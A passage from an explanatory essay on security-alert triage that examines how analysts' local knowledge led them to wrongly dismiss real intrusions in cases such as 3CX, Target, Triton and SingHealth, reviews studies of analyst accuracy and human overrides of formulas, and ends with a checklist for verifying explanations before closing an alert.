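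The customers knew that they used 3CX, that the program really came from 3CX, and that it had recently updated itself. The signature showed who had supplied the file, but it would have been valid whether or not the update was safe, because the malicious code was in libraries that 3CX had bundled with the application. The researcher Patrick Wardle pointed out in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack* that Apple had also checked the Mac version for malware and found none.

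Nick Galea, the supplier's chief executive, told CyberScoop that security tools quite often flag phone applications because of how such applications work. His company uploaded the program to VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. None flagged it, he said, "so we just left it at that."

The history of false alarms made a harmless cause more likely, but it didn't explain why detections had jumped on 22 March. If the ordinary workings of a phone application were the cause, earlier versions should have set off the same alerts. 3CX could have checked whether the new version did anything the old one didn't.

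The clean scan was also weak evidence. VirusTotal's engines mostly examine the file itself, while SentinelOne's product had reacted to what the program did when it ran. A newly built malicious file may pass such a scan just as a harmless one would. Galea said his team repeated the scan a few days later with the same result, according to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), a summary of a report in The Register. The second scan gave some further evidence, since the engines could have started detecting the file by then, but it had the same weakness as the first.

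After the news broke, the security vendor Elastic published facts that fit the update explanation badly. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Elastic users protected from SUDDENICON's supply chain attack* (2023), the signed program downloaded icon files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the intruders had hidden the addresses of their own servers at the end of those files. Many harmless programs contact GitHub, so a customer couldn't have concluded from that alone that the program was malicious. 3CX could have judged this much better, because it should have known whether its phone application had any reason to contact GitHub.

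The malicious code also waited about seven days after installation before it downloaded anything, and Elastic Security Labs warned that some users might see no alert until then. A recent update would be a poor explanation for an alert that first appeared a week later.

One customer asked 3CX to check with SentinelOne whether the alert was a false positive. A support employee replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call and invited customers to post whatever they learned. Customers had to judge the alert without knowing what the program had done, which SentinelOne knew, or what it was supposed to do, which 3CX knew. Managed security providers and their clients can end up in a similar position.

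In the 3CX breach, writing an exception was a worse mistake than closing an alert. SentinelOne's product had been blocking the 3CX application and had uninstalled it on some computers. Customers who wrote no exception lost some of their phone service but stayed protected, while those who wrote one allowed the malicious version to run. Elastic Security Labs advised users of every security product not to write exceptions for shellcode or code injection alerts about 3CX.

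### The Zoom links that were harmless

During the same week, Microsoft Defender classified many harmless links to Zoom, the video-meeting service, as malicious. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the SANS Technology Institute, a security training college, compared the two events to illustrate how hard it is for security teams to judge alerts about other companies' products.

The two alerts must have looked similar to many analysts, because in both cases a security tool flagged a popular communications product from a legitimate supplier and many customers complained at once. An analyst who called the Zoom alert a false alarm because "everyone uses Zoom and everyone is getting this" was right, but the same reasoning gave the wrong answer for 3CX.

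The number of complaints could not distinguish the two cases, because a vendor's mistake and a poisoned update both reach thousands of customers at once. The contents of the alerts were more useful. Defender had flagged some web addresses, and it was easy to find a legitimate business reason for visiting them. SentinelOne had reported specific actions by the 3CX program, and a business reason for using 3CX didn't explain why it would inject code into another program.

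Ullrich also suggested that the flood of Zoom alerts might have caused teams to ignore valid warnings from Defender. This is a guess about how people reacted, but it fits the junior analyst's problem. Every correct override makes the next one feel safer, even when the next alert has a different cause.

### Neiman Marcus and a familiar name

The American department store chain Neiman Marcus is often cited as a case where analysts mistook alerts for ordinary activity, but there is little published evidence that they did. Intruders entered its network in March 2013 and collected customers' card details from 16 July to 30 October. The registers deleted the malicious software every day and the intruders reinstalled it, which produced nearly 60,000 alerts. Bloomberg Businessweek reported these facts in early 2014 from the company's internal investigation, and other outlets repeated its report.

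Gizmodo's *Neiman Marcus Missed 60,000 Alerts As Hackers Stole Credit Card Info* reports a company spokeswoman's explanation that the intruders had given their software almost the same name as the official payment program, and that the alerts made up only about 1% of daily log entries. We Live Security, a news site run by the antivirus company ESET, adds that the endpoint tool had flagged the software's behavior without recognizing the software itself as malicious.

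The company's figures are consistent. If the 60,000 entries fell in the 107 days of card theft, there were about 560 a day. If they made up 1% of the log, the whole log had about 56,000 entries a day, which matches the spokeswoman's "tens of thousands".

Her two explanations describe different failures, however. Analysts may have read the entries, taken them to refer to the payment program and dismissed the alerts. But if the entries were in a log that nobody could read, the name probably made no difference. She called them entries in the endpoint protection logs, which don't necessarily reach an analyst's queue. The company's account of the name doesn't show that any analyst saw it and relied on it.

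If an analyst did rely on that explanation, checking the file would have disproved it. The intruders gave their program a name similar to the real one's, but it was a different file, so its fingerprint (a short code calculated from a file's contents) could not have matched. That comparison requires a record of the genuine file, which a company should be able to get for its own payment software.

The clearest use of local knowledge in this case was Neiman Marcus's decision to turn off its endpoint tool's automatic blocking, which could have stopped the malware, because it hampered legitimate maintenance programs. The reason was presumably true, and the problem is familiar to companies that run overnight scripts. But the reason applied only to the maintenance programs, and the company turned off blocking for all software on the protected machines. An exception for those programs alone would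 have left the intruders less room, if the product allowed one.

The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Neiman Marcus missed 60,000 alerts about card hack* reports that the company first estimated the breach had exposed 1.1 million cards, then lowered the figure to 350,000. Criminals had used about 9,200 of them.

### Target and a decision without a published reason

Intruders stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in late 2013. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2014 that a malware detector made by FireEye had raised alerts on 30 November and again on 2 December. Target's monitoring staff in Bangalore reported the alerts to the security team in Minneapolis, which didn't stop the attack. Target began to respond in earnest only after the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December.

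A Target spokeswoman said that the company's security team had evaluated the activity behind the alerts and decided that it did not warrant immediate follow-up. She didn't say what the team thought the activity was. The team may have had a local explanation, such as a known test or a familiar server, but it may also have thought that the tool was unreliable or put the alerts behind more urgent ones.

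According to Businessweek, Target's antivirus software had also reported suspicious behavior around Thanksgiving, on the same server that FireEye's detector had identified. A false alarm is less likely when two products with different methods flag the same machine. But an unusual legitimate program on that server could also have set off both, so the team had good reason to look again but not proof of an intrusion.

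Target had also turned off an option that would have deleted the malware automatically. Security teams often prefer to make that decision themselves, for reasons like those at Neiman Marcus, and this is reasonable if someone then decides promptly. With automatic protection off, both retailers depended on analysts to act on the alerts.

### Alerts that nobody read

CISA's red teams have recorded a simpler failure. In an exercise described in November 2024, an endpoint tool at an American critical infrastructure organisation blocked the red team's first phishing payload and raised an alert, but the organisation's defenders did not read or respond to it. In another exercise, published in February 2023, the red team took 13 measurable actions to provoke a response from a large organisation's defenders, but they did not detect the team.

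An intruder has the same freedom whether an alert goes unopened or an analyst wrongly closes it. But better local knowledge wouldn't help with an unopened alert, because nobody has judged the activity to be legitimate. The remedy would have to be more staff, fewer alerts or a tool that blocks more by default.

These exercises have an advantage over most breaches as evidence because the red team records what it did and when, so investigators don't have to reconstruct the attack from the surviving logs. They can also ask the defenders about a known event soon afterwards, before lawyers and spokespeople become involved.

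### A safety system that seemed to have broken

In June 2017, a Triconex safety controller stopped working at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controller, made by Schneider Electric, was meant to shut down the plant if conditions became dangerous. Two months later, six of the controllers failed at once, and investigators found malware that intruders had written, which became known as Triton or Trisis. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) confirmed in a December alert that the malware was designed specifically to interfere with Triconex controllers.

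In June, the people responsible for the chemical plant treated the shutdown as an equipment problem and returned the plant to service. Machines at a chemical plant break, and engineers know from experience what a broken machine looks like, so the explanation relied on local knowledge, as a local explanation for a security alert does. However, no vendor model was involved, and the first alarm was the shutdown itself.

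Accounts of the Triton/Trisis attack disagree about who was to blame for the warning signs missed in June. Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) reports a conference talk in which Julian Gutmanis, who helped investigate the August shutdown, said that Schneider had collected logs and diagnostics in June, attributed the failure to a mechanical problem and missed several warning signs. Schneider replied that it had not been on site and that the customer had removed the main processors and sent them to a laboratory in California. It said this had cleared their memory, so it could only test whether the parts worked.

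According to Schneider, the laboratory found no fault in the equipment it tested. This was evidence against the mechanical explanation, because a broken part should show some sign of being broken. It didn't prove an attack, since the test could have missed an intermittent fault. The shutdown remained unexplained, but the plant went back into operation anyway.

Acting on the explanation also damaged the evidence against it, because engineers who suspect a faulty part naturally remove it and send it away for repair. If they had suspected an intruder, they would have wanted to copy the memory first.

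Jack Rhysider interviewed Gutmanis and another investigator, Naser Aldossary, for his podcast *Darknet Diaries*. Gutmanis recalled that when the plant first asked for his help after the August shutdown, he heard that it had mechanical problems and that the call was no big deal. Nobody mentioned the June shutdown, which staff had filed as an equipment failure, so the investigators did not know that the August shutdown was the second, which would have made it look like part of a series.

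Local knowledge helped reveal the attack in August. Logs showed that a computer in the plant had sent configuration changes to the controllers on a Friday evening, when few staff were working. Nobody had approved changes for that time. The engineers then found an unauthorised remote session on the computer. A vendor without the plant's schedule would have seen the computer doing its normal job of configuring controllers.

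Aldossary noticed a folder named after HP, the printer manufacturer, on one of the engineering computers. The name suggested an innocent explanation, but when he asked the engineer beside him, he learned that the plant had no HP printers. That answer was enough to refute the explanation. The folder also contained a component of the programming language Python, which seemed out of place there.

The controllers had also produced an alert that operators understood correctly but shouldn't have dismissed. Each controller has a physical key, and engineers can change its program over the network only when the key is in the "Program" position. Operators saw a daily alert that keys were in the wrong position and cleared it. Rhysider thought laziness was probably to blame, since the walk from the control room took about ten minutes. The alert was accurate, and staff were probably right that a colleague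 had left the key there. The intruders looked for controllers with the key in the "Program" position and found six.

### SingHealth and the wait for proof

The attack on SingHealth, a group of public healthcare institutions in Singapore, led to one of the most detailed public inquiries into a missed intrusion. *Singapore Population-scale Data Breach* (2019) reproduces the summary of the Committee of Inquiry's 454-page report. Between 27 June and 4 July 2018, intruders copied the personal details of almost 1.5 million patients and the medication records of about 159,000 of them. They specifically sought the prime minister's records.

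The first warning came from people who knew the systems. Administrators at IHiS, the company that ran SingHealth's technology, noticed unauthorised logins and failed attempts to reach the patient database on 11 June, and similar activity on 12, 13 and 26 June. The intruders didn't get a working password for the database until 26 June, so the company had about two weeks to stop the theft before it began.

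In the SingHealth cyber attack, an employee warned his superiors through an internal chat group on 13 June, while the manager responsible for responding to incidents was on leave. *SingHealth cyber attack COI* (Daud, 2018) summarises the manager's testimony that he was "not concerned" when he returned on 18 June and that he waited for a forensic analysis. He believed that he needed to report an attack only if he had proof that it had succeeded.

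His reason was a rule about which events counted as incidents, not a local explanation in the usual sense, which would have attributed the logins to legitimate activity. But it had the same effect as a bad local explanation, because it let him treat a pattern of suspicious events as something that could wait. He had evidently applied a similar rule before. Infected workstations had sent suspicious queries to the database in January 2018, and nobody reported them, according to IAPP's *Security incident involved in SingHealth data breach never reported*. The manager testified that nobody had investigated where the workstations were or whether malware had infected them.

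The rule would have required a report by 4 July at the latest. That day the employee wrote to the chat group that somebody seemed to have got into the database, that the attack was under way, and that "We really need to escalate into incident". The manager didn't report it. On 6 July he wrote that once they escalated to management there would be "no day, no night". Senior managers at IHiS learned of the attack on 9 July, and SingHealth's senior management and the national cyber security agency the next day.

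His behavior stayed the same after his stated reason stopped applying, which suggests that the reason had little influence on it. He told the inquiry that he had asked himself what he would get from reporting the attack and concluded that more people would chase him for updates. The committee also found evidence that staff feared a false alarm would reflect badly on them.

In terms of the cost rule for closing alerts, the manager weighed the consequences for himself and his team, while patients would bear most of the loss from a missed attack. A false alarm would have been embarrassing and certain to cause work, whereas an unreported intrusion was only a possibility. Somebody in that position has a motive to accept a weak explanation, however well they know the network.

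The committee recommended that IHiS clearly define an attempt to compromise a system as a reportable incident in its response plan. It praised several administrators for noticing suspicious activity on their own systems, but found that they couldn't connect it with the methods of a skilled attacker. A security specialist might have recognised what the abnormalities meant together.

A leading antivirus company also misjudged the malware, at first indicating that a sample sent to it was benign, according to The Edge Singapore's *SingHealth hackers' sophisticated malware fooled even top anti-virus experts*. An IHiS analyst who received that verdict would have had an outside opinion as reassuring and as mistaken as 3CX's clean scan.

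### An alert that could have looked normal

In 2023, by contrast, a local rule at the US State Department found an intrusion that Microsoft, its cloud email vendor, had missed. The department's security staff had written the rule, known internally as "Big Yellow Taxi", to examine a log of mailbox access. On 15 June the department's SOC detected anomalies in access to its mail. The next day it saw several alerts from the rule and contacted Microsoft.

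The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated the intrusion, reported in 2024 that the activity behind the alerts could have been mistaken for normal. The rule had produced false positives before, which gave analysts a reason to dismiss these alerts too, but the staff investigated them.

They had found one part of a much larger attack. Intruders whom Microsoft linked to China had obtained one of the company's signing keys and were using it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. They had used the forged tokens to read mail at 22 organisations, including other parts of the US government. Microsoft first assumed that the intruders were stealing genuine tokens, probably with malware on customers' devices, and discovered the forgery only after further analysis.

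Microsoft could see activity across all its customers, but the forged tokens made the intruders look like users who had logged in properly. The State Department knew what was normal in its own environment. According to a government advisory, the application that opened the mailboxes did not normally do so there. The same access might have been unremarkable at an organisation that regularly used that application.

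The department also needed access to the log that the rule examined, which came with one of Microsoft's more expensive licences. Many customers didn't have that log, so their analysts couldn't have seen such an event, however well they knew their own mail systems.

The State Department's staff, like the administrators at SingHealth, used local knowledge to identify something abnormal, while people at 3CX's customers used it to identify something as normal. Either judgment can be wrong, but a mistaken suspicion usually leads to an unnecessary investigation, while a mistaken reassurance can leave an intruder in the network. The State Department's staff had also written their knowledge down as a rule before the attack, so nobody had to remember during the attack which application normally opened the mail.

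### Correct dismissals leave no report

All but the last of these cases make local explanations look dangerous, partly because investigations follow explanations that failed badly enough to cause harm. Nobody commissions an inquiry when an analyst correctly attributes an alert to a script that IT runs every month, so investigators can't tell from the failures how many similar explanations were correct.

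In the imaginary SOC with 10,000 alerts, closing every marked alert would miss one intrusion if 5% of intrusions had the marks and 18 if 90% did. An inquiry into one missed intrusion could read almost the same in both cases, describing a familiar account, a plausible reason and a fact that somebody should have checked.

Investigated breaches also give a distorted picture of how often intruders look ordinary. Suppose half of all intrusions look ordinary, and a SOC stops the other half early. If only the missed intrusions become large breaches with public reports, every intrusion in the reports will look ordinary. A reader might wrongly conclude that an ordinary appearance is worthless as evidence that activity is benign, even though only half of the attacks had it. The reports also omit intrusions that nobody ever discovers, which may look even more ordinary.

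The facts that refuted these explanations need the same caution. Investigators already know which alert mattered, so they can search the records for anything that contradicted the explanation. If they examined correct dismissals as closely, they would probably find unexplained details there too. For example, several of the supercomputing center's harmless scanners had no documentation, which would have counted as a warning sign in a breach report. The more often records are missing when nothing is wrong, the less a missing record should worry an analyst.

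The people who explain these failures often have an interest in the explanation. Neiman Marcus blamed a clever disguise and an enormous log rather than a possible lack of monitoring. Schneider and Gutmanis each put most of the responsibility for what happened in June 2017 on somebody else. Galea admitted that his company had responded poorly, which makes his account more believable, but he was still defending the company. Testimony at the SingHealth inquiry is better evidence because witnesses had to answer questions and the messages they had sent at the time survived.

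Red-team exercises avoid part of the selection bias, since the team writes up what it did whether or not the defenders noticed. But CISA publishes only some of its exercises, choosing those with lessons for other organisations. Its teams also imitate capable intruders, so even a complete set of results would be weak evidence of how defenders handle ordinary criminals.

Unlike the other cases, the State Department's includes some evidence of alarms that staff presumably dismissed correctly. The review board recorded that the department's rule had raised false alarms before, but did not say how many. Those alarms appear in a public report only because the next alert from the same rule turned out to be real.

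## How well do analysts tell a good local reason from a bad one?

Breach reports describe a few judgments that failed. To find out how often analysts judge correctly, and whether they have the right reason when they do, researchers have to give them alerts with known causes and ask them to explain their decisions. Moosmann and colleagues reviewed 257 documents from the past two decades and found only one comparable study, in which four analysts picked their justifications from prepared answers. Moosmann's team then ran a larger study with 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking part of Europe.

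### Six alerts from the analysts' own SOC

In April 2025, the researchers took six cases from the SOC's own records, with a total of 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events. The cases were several weeks old, so the analysts were unlikely to remember them, but the network had not changed since. The researchers confirmed the cause of each case using the SOC's incident records and its asset database, which lists each machine's role, owner and past activity.

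The analysts had their usual tools and access rights, and 30 minutes for all six cases. They could not talk to each other or use AI. For each case, they decided whether the alert was a true or false positive and explained why in their own words. Three reviewers accepted explanations that showed an understanding of the cause or would be useful to another analyst. They rejected "Everything is normal" and any explanation for a wrong decision.

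| Case | The study's label | Right decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False positive | 12 | 8 |
| Outgoing traffic from software developers | False positive | 11 | 1 |
| Machine contacting a server that controls malware | True positive | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | False positive | 9 | 2 |
| Dropped wireless traffic | False positive | 9 | 3 |
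| Malicious PowerShell script | True positive | 10 | 4 |

Of the 72 decisions, 60 were right (83%), but only 22 of those came with a correct explanation, while 35 came with a wrong or vague one and three with none. The study's headline figure is 22, although the totals for the six cases add up to 23.

The 83% is less impressive given that an analyst who called every case a false positive would have scored 67%. The analysts recognised 41 of 48 false positives and 19 of 24 true positives. Three analysts cleared the machine that was trying to reach the malware server. The network had blocked that connection, but the block doesn't explain why the machine attempted it. One participant gave the reason "action was prevented, it is OK", though the study doesn't identify which case this was about.

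### The scan and the developers' traffic

Analysts used local knowledge well in the case of the scheduled scan. The asset database identified the source as the organisation's vulnerability scanner, and two thirds of the analysts gave that as the reason. One of the others wrote only "client access to the internet".

The developers' traffic was harmless because the SOC had a firewall rule that explicitly allowed it. Eleven analysts judged it correctly, but the reviewers accepted only one analyst's explanation, "developer test", which one of the three reviewers had at first thought too vague. Eight of the others gave explanations that the reviewers rejected, and two gave none. Some participants confirmed that they had closed cases because something felt normal, and analysts in earlier interviews had also described relying on hunches.

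One analyst explained the developers' traffic as "download Ubuntu", a version of Linux. The explanation may have been accurate, but this SOC treats software downloads as worth investigating because they can hide malicious activity. The analyst made the right decision for a reason that should normally have led to an investigation. An exception based on that reason would have covered far more traffic than the firewall rule did.

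An analyst's sense that something is normal may work well on developers' traffic but badly on an intruder who has taken over a developer's machine, since the intruder's traffic would have the same familiar features. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which describes a method for evaluating SOC reports, criticizes one report for a similar weakness. The report called an alert a false positive because the traffic was "confirmed to be used for business purposes", but didn't explain how that business use could have produced the specially crafted characters that set off the alert.

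Moosmann and colleagues accept that some participants may have understood a case but explained it badly, since they had little practice in writing explanations and about five minutes per case. The 22 correct explanations are therefore a low estimate of how often the analysts understood the cause, and the 60 right decisions are a high estimate because some were probably guesses.

### A false positive that may have been real

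Windows computers regularly contact a Microsoft address to check whether they are online. In the fourth case, the SIEM raised two alerts about 31,518 events of this kind in 24 hours. The study labels the case a trivial false positive, and nine analysts agreed. However, a footnote in the same paper calls it "a true alarm" because, although such traffic is legitimate, this machine should never have generated it. The machine was an internal load balancer, which spreads incoming work across several servers.

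If the footnote is right, the nine analysts were wrong and the other three were right. The number of correct decisions would fall from 60 to 54 out of 72, with analysts recognising 32 of 36 false positives (89%) but only 22 of 36 true positives (61%). One of the three who called this case real gave the most correct explanations in the study, but the other two were among the three analysts the researchers considered weakest, so they may not all have noticed the same problem.

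The footnote could be a mistake, or it could mean that the alert had correctly revealed a harmless fault in the device's settings. Either way, "that's just Windows checking its connection" accurately describes the traffic but is a poor reason to close the alert, because it is general knowledge about Microsoft's software that a vendor would also have. The local fact is that this machine should not have been sending the traffic, which counts against closing the alert.

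### Information that analysts had but did not find

In a questionnaire after the exercise, participants often complained of "missing information". They wanted to know what a machine was for, who owned an address or which ports were involved. Nearly all of this was in the logs or the asset database. Moosmann and colleagues concluded that the analysts had trouble finding and filtering it under time pressure. Participants said the tools made relevant fields hard to locate.

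The three analysts the researchers identified as strongest compared several log fields, checked the SIEM against the asset database and looked for related events. For the malicious script, one of them inferred from a hacking tool's name and an unfamiliar user that an outside firm was running a penetration test. If the test caused the alert, Yang and colleagues would have called it a benign trigger, but this study labels it a true positive.

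Neither experience nor confidence seemed to predict good explanations. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, while another with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several correct explanations. One of the weakest participants was very confident and finished in 18 minutes without looking at the addresses or domains in the alerts. These are only examples, and a sample of 12 people could hardly support a statistical test. No participant had worked as a SOC analyst for more than three years, so we can't tell from this study whether a decade on the same network would help.

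The study has other serious limits. The researchers studied one SOC and picked the six cases by hand, and two of the three reviewers had helped choose the cases. The differences between cases are also uncertain. If the scan and the malware connection had been equally hard to classify, a gap as large as 12 correct classifications against 9 would still have appeared about 8% of the time.

Most participants thought 30 minutes was too short. The exercise also did not allow them to consult colleagues, which 92% said they normally do when unsure. A colleague who knew about the firewall rule could have explained the developers' traffic in a sentence. The alerts came mainly from the SIEM's standard rules, and neither of the true positives involved an intruder imitating the organisation's routine work. The study is therefore a much better test of whether analysts recognise ordinary harmless activity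 than of whether such an intruder could fool them.

### Security knowledge and knowledge of one network

Ben-Asher and Gonzalez (2015) tried to separate what analysts know about attacks from what they know about a particular network. They built a simplified intrusion detection system for a small imaginary network and showed its events to people with and without a background in security. The participants marked individual events as malicious and decided whether a sequence of events was an attack.

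In a study by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, participants with more security knowledge recognised more of the malicious events and wrongly flagged fewer of the harmless ones. Their knowledge helped much less in deciding whether a whole sequence of events was an attack. Ben-Asher and Gonzalez concluded that judging a sequence accurately also requires knowledge of the particular network, as Goodall and colleagues had argued from interviews.

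A security expert can tell that two events in the 2 a.m. script, the hidden window and the download, are typical of malware. But whether the whole sequence, including the deployment account and the machines the script reached, adds up to an attack depends on what IT had planned. The experiment compared people with different amounts of security knowledge, and the network was new to all of them. It is evidence that general knowledge was not enough, but it didn't test whether knowing the network would have filled the gap, so that remains an inference. It also can't show whether someone who knew the network well would have been too quick to call an attack routine.

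### When the background story comes first

Knowledge about a case may also change what a person notices in the evidence. Sunde and Dror (2021), in *A hierarchy of expert performance (HEP) applied to digital forensics*, tested this on digital forensic examiners, who search computers for evidence of crimes. According to Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts*, they gave the same hard drive to 53 examiners from eight countries. Some examiners got only basic information, while others also heard that the suspect had confessed, that she had a strong motive, or that the police thought someone had framed her.

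Examiners who had reason to think the suspect innocent reported the fewest pieces of evidence, and those given a story suggesting guilt reported the most. The Justice Gap adds that a group with only weak grounds for suspicion reported significantly more than others. The story affected how many observations examiners made, so it influenced their search as well as their conclusions. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* reports that the examiners also agreed poorly with each other.

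A SOC analyst who begins with "IT runs that script every month" is like an examiner who believes the suspect is innocent. The analyst may read less of the log, or assume an unfamiliar download is part of the update. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because forensic examiners have more time and a different task than analysts, and nobody has repeated it with alerts.

Sunde and Dror's remedy also fits triage imperfectly. According to Simply Forensic's *A study shows Digital forensics experts prone to bias*, they recommend giving examiners only the context relevant to their task. An examiner doesn't need to know about a confession, because it doesn't alter what is on a hard drive. A maintenance schedule is useful evidence of what caused an alert, but an analyst who sees it may stop looking for other causes.

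### What happens when staff overrule a formula

Researchers in other fields have measured whether decisions get better or worse when staff with private information overrule a formula, but SOC studies have not. Meehl used his broken leg example to argue about when people should overrule a formula. The measurements come mostly from hiring, retail stock and sales forecasts, where outcomes are easier to see than in security.

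*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 companies that recruited people for low-skilled service jobs. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could also use interviews and résumés and hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. On average, the 445 managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. The researchers measured success by how long new workers stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the companies had to pay for training.

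Introducing the hiring test made workers stay about 25% longer. But managers who made exceptions to its recommendations at a rate one standard deviation above average hired workers who stayed 6% to 7% less time, even after the researchers adjusted for location and, in the fullest analysis, applicant quality. If the managers had mostly been using good private information, their exceptions should have improved the results.

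Hoffman and colleagues also looked at applicants whom a manager had passed over for lower-rated ones but who were hired at the same location in a later month. Passed-over green applicants stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The difference between passed-over greens and the yellows chosen ahead of them was only about 4%, and too uncertain to mean much. At the subset of companies with data on output per hour, managers who made more exceptions didn't get more productive workers.

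The study wasn't a randomised experiment, and the data didn't include job offers. If a green applicant declined an offer and a yellow one accepted, the manager would seem to have overruled the test. The researchers tried to rule this out by looking only at cases with enough green applicants to fill every job, and they found the same result. An interview impression is also weaker private information than a maintenance record, since nobody can look it up.

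*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) describes an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override the recommendations of a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. Overrides lowered profitability for mature and declining products but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. The merchants probably had more to add on newer products because the tool had less sales history for them.

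Kesavan and Kushwaha later worked with Dayton Steele on a second experiment, *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*. This time, merchants at a spare-parts chain could change the forecast that went into a stock-control algorithm. Profitability was 4.92% higher on average than with no human intervention. The sample had 24 merchants and 17,476 products, of which only 521 were in the growth stage, so new products are unlikely to account for the whole gain.

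The two experiments differ in more than one way, so we can't be sure why one produced a loss and the other a gain. But the results fit the idea that people are better at supplying a fact than at deciding how much weight to give it. In a SOC, supplying a fact would mean giving the detection model the information that IT is updating this machine tonight and having it score the script again. An analyst who closes the alert is also deciding that this fact outweighs all the model's other evidence.

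In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe individual overrides in more detail, also at a car parts retailer. In one product category, managers overrode the model in 48% of stocking decisions. About four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. In another 10% of decisions, managers left the recommendation alone when they could have improved it. Their overrides were useful for new products and products with volatile demand.

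The managers also responded to other people's interests. Independent store owners, who tended to regard the model as a sales ploy, wanted to buy less stock. Managers overrode the model about as often for these stores as for the company's own, but 37% of the overrides for independent stores cut the order, compared with 7% for company stores, and these decisions were worse. An analyst may face similar pressure from administrators who want their scripts to run without interruption, and who may also supply the local explanation.

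Sales planners adjust computer forecasts to allow for exceptional circumstances, much as analysts use local explanations to override detections. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts for *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve accuracy than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. In an earlier working paper, Fildes and colleagues had found that planners used information suggesting higher demand far less effectively than information suggesting lower demand. They took this as a sign of optimism.

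By analogy, analysts should be more careful with an explanation that leads to the result they want, which in triage is usually "harmless" because it ends the work. The analogy is limited because "harmless" is nearly always the right answer in a SOC, unlike a rise in sales.

Some private reasons are good and recur often enough for a formula to learn them. In *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, store managers improved on an automated ordering system because they considered the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that fuller shelves could bring, both of which the system ignored. The researchers built a method that learned from the managers' changes. It did better than the managers, spreading the handling work more evenly with about the same amount of stock.

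These results don't give an error rate for SOC analysts. A company that orders too many brake pads can eventually count the ones it didn't sell, so its managers have some chance to learn. Analysts who wrongly close an alert may never find out, so their judgment may improve more slowly with practice, although their local knowledge is often more specific than a manager's hunch about demand. As in these results, analysts' overrides probably help most when they know something recent that the detection couldn't have learned, and do harm when they treat the power to override as a general licence to disagree.

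### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have tested analysts who override a learned vendor model, with and without local knowledge, on alerts that include disguised intrusions. The nearest studies each lack at least one of these elements. Moosmann and colleagues studied real analysts with real local knowledge, but included no disguised intrusions. They also describe work in which 30 professional analysts from the US Army Research Laboratory triaged alarms, but the alarms came from a simulation made years before, so none of the analysts could know the network from daily work. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) used simulated analysts, who had no local knowledge, and tested them on UNSW-NB15, a laboratory dataset.

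Researchers could run the missing experiment with two organisations that use the same endpoint product. A red team would launch scripts through each organisation's deployment system, using the usual account at the usual hour, and the researchers would mix the resulting alerts with ordinary ones. Analysts from both organisations would then judge both sets of alerts. Each analyst would know only one of the networks, so differences between the two groups of analysts would largely cancel out.

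The researchers would need to measure separately how many harmless alerts and how many intrusions the analysts closed. Suppose that analysts closed 60% of harmless alerts and 20% of disguised intrusions on the unfamiliar network, and 95% of harmless alerts and 50% of disguised intrusions on their own. These invented numbers illustrate why accuracy alone would mislead. In the SOC with 10,000 alerts and 20 intrusions, all of them disguised, the results would be as follows.

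| | Without local knowledge | With local knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless alerts closed | 5,988 | 9,481 |
| Intrusions closed | 4 | 10 |
| Alerts left to investigate | 4,008 | 509 |
| Share of all alerts judged correctly | 60% | 95% |

Local knowledge would make the analysts look far more accurate and save 3,499 investigations, but they would miss six more intrusions. At $25 per investigation, the saving is about $14,600 for each extra missed intrusion, which would not be worth it if a missed intrusion cost $50,000, as in the earlier laptop example. If analysts closed only 25% of disguised intrusions on their own network, they would miss one more instead of six, and the saving would easily be worth it.

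The experiment would be hard to do well. To get enough data, researchers would have to include many more intrusions than a SOC normally sees, which could make the analysts unusually suspicious. If 12 analysts each judged five disguised intrusions on each network, there would be 60 such decisions per condition, which should be enough to distinguish a miss rate of 20% from one of 50%, but probably not 10% from 20%. Researchers could avoid the suspicion by slipping the red team's alerts into the normal queue without warning, but at a realistic rate, collecting 60 decisions could take years.

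## How can a local explanation be checked before an alert is closed?

An analyst can test a local explanation before relying on it, even though nobody has measured how often disguised intrusions fool analysts who know the network. Five questions cover most of what can go wrong. The better the answers, the less often an intrusion would come with the same explanation, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

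Suppose the IT department filed a change ticket for this Sunday's run of the 2 a.m. script. The ticket lists 400 laptops and servers, a window from 2 to 3 a.m., the deployment account, and the fingerprints of the script and the file it will install.

| Question | Weak answer at 2 a.m. | Better answer at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Does the explanation concern this event, and not only events like it? | IT runs that script every month | IT scheduled a run on this machine tonight |
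| Would it have predicted the alert beforehand? | Scripts often set off alerts | The same script set off the same alert on these machines last month |
| Does its support come from a source that an intruder on that machine could not alter? | The file has the right name | Someone approved the ticket on Thursday, in a system with a separate login |
| Does it cover every feature of the alert? | The ticket explains the account and the hour | The ticket also explains the download and the stopped service |
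| Is it still current? | The machine was on last month's list | The machine is on tonight's list, and nobody has postponed the job |

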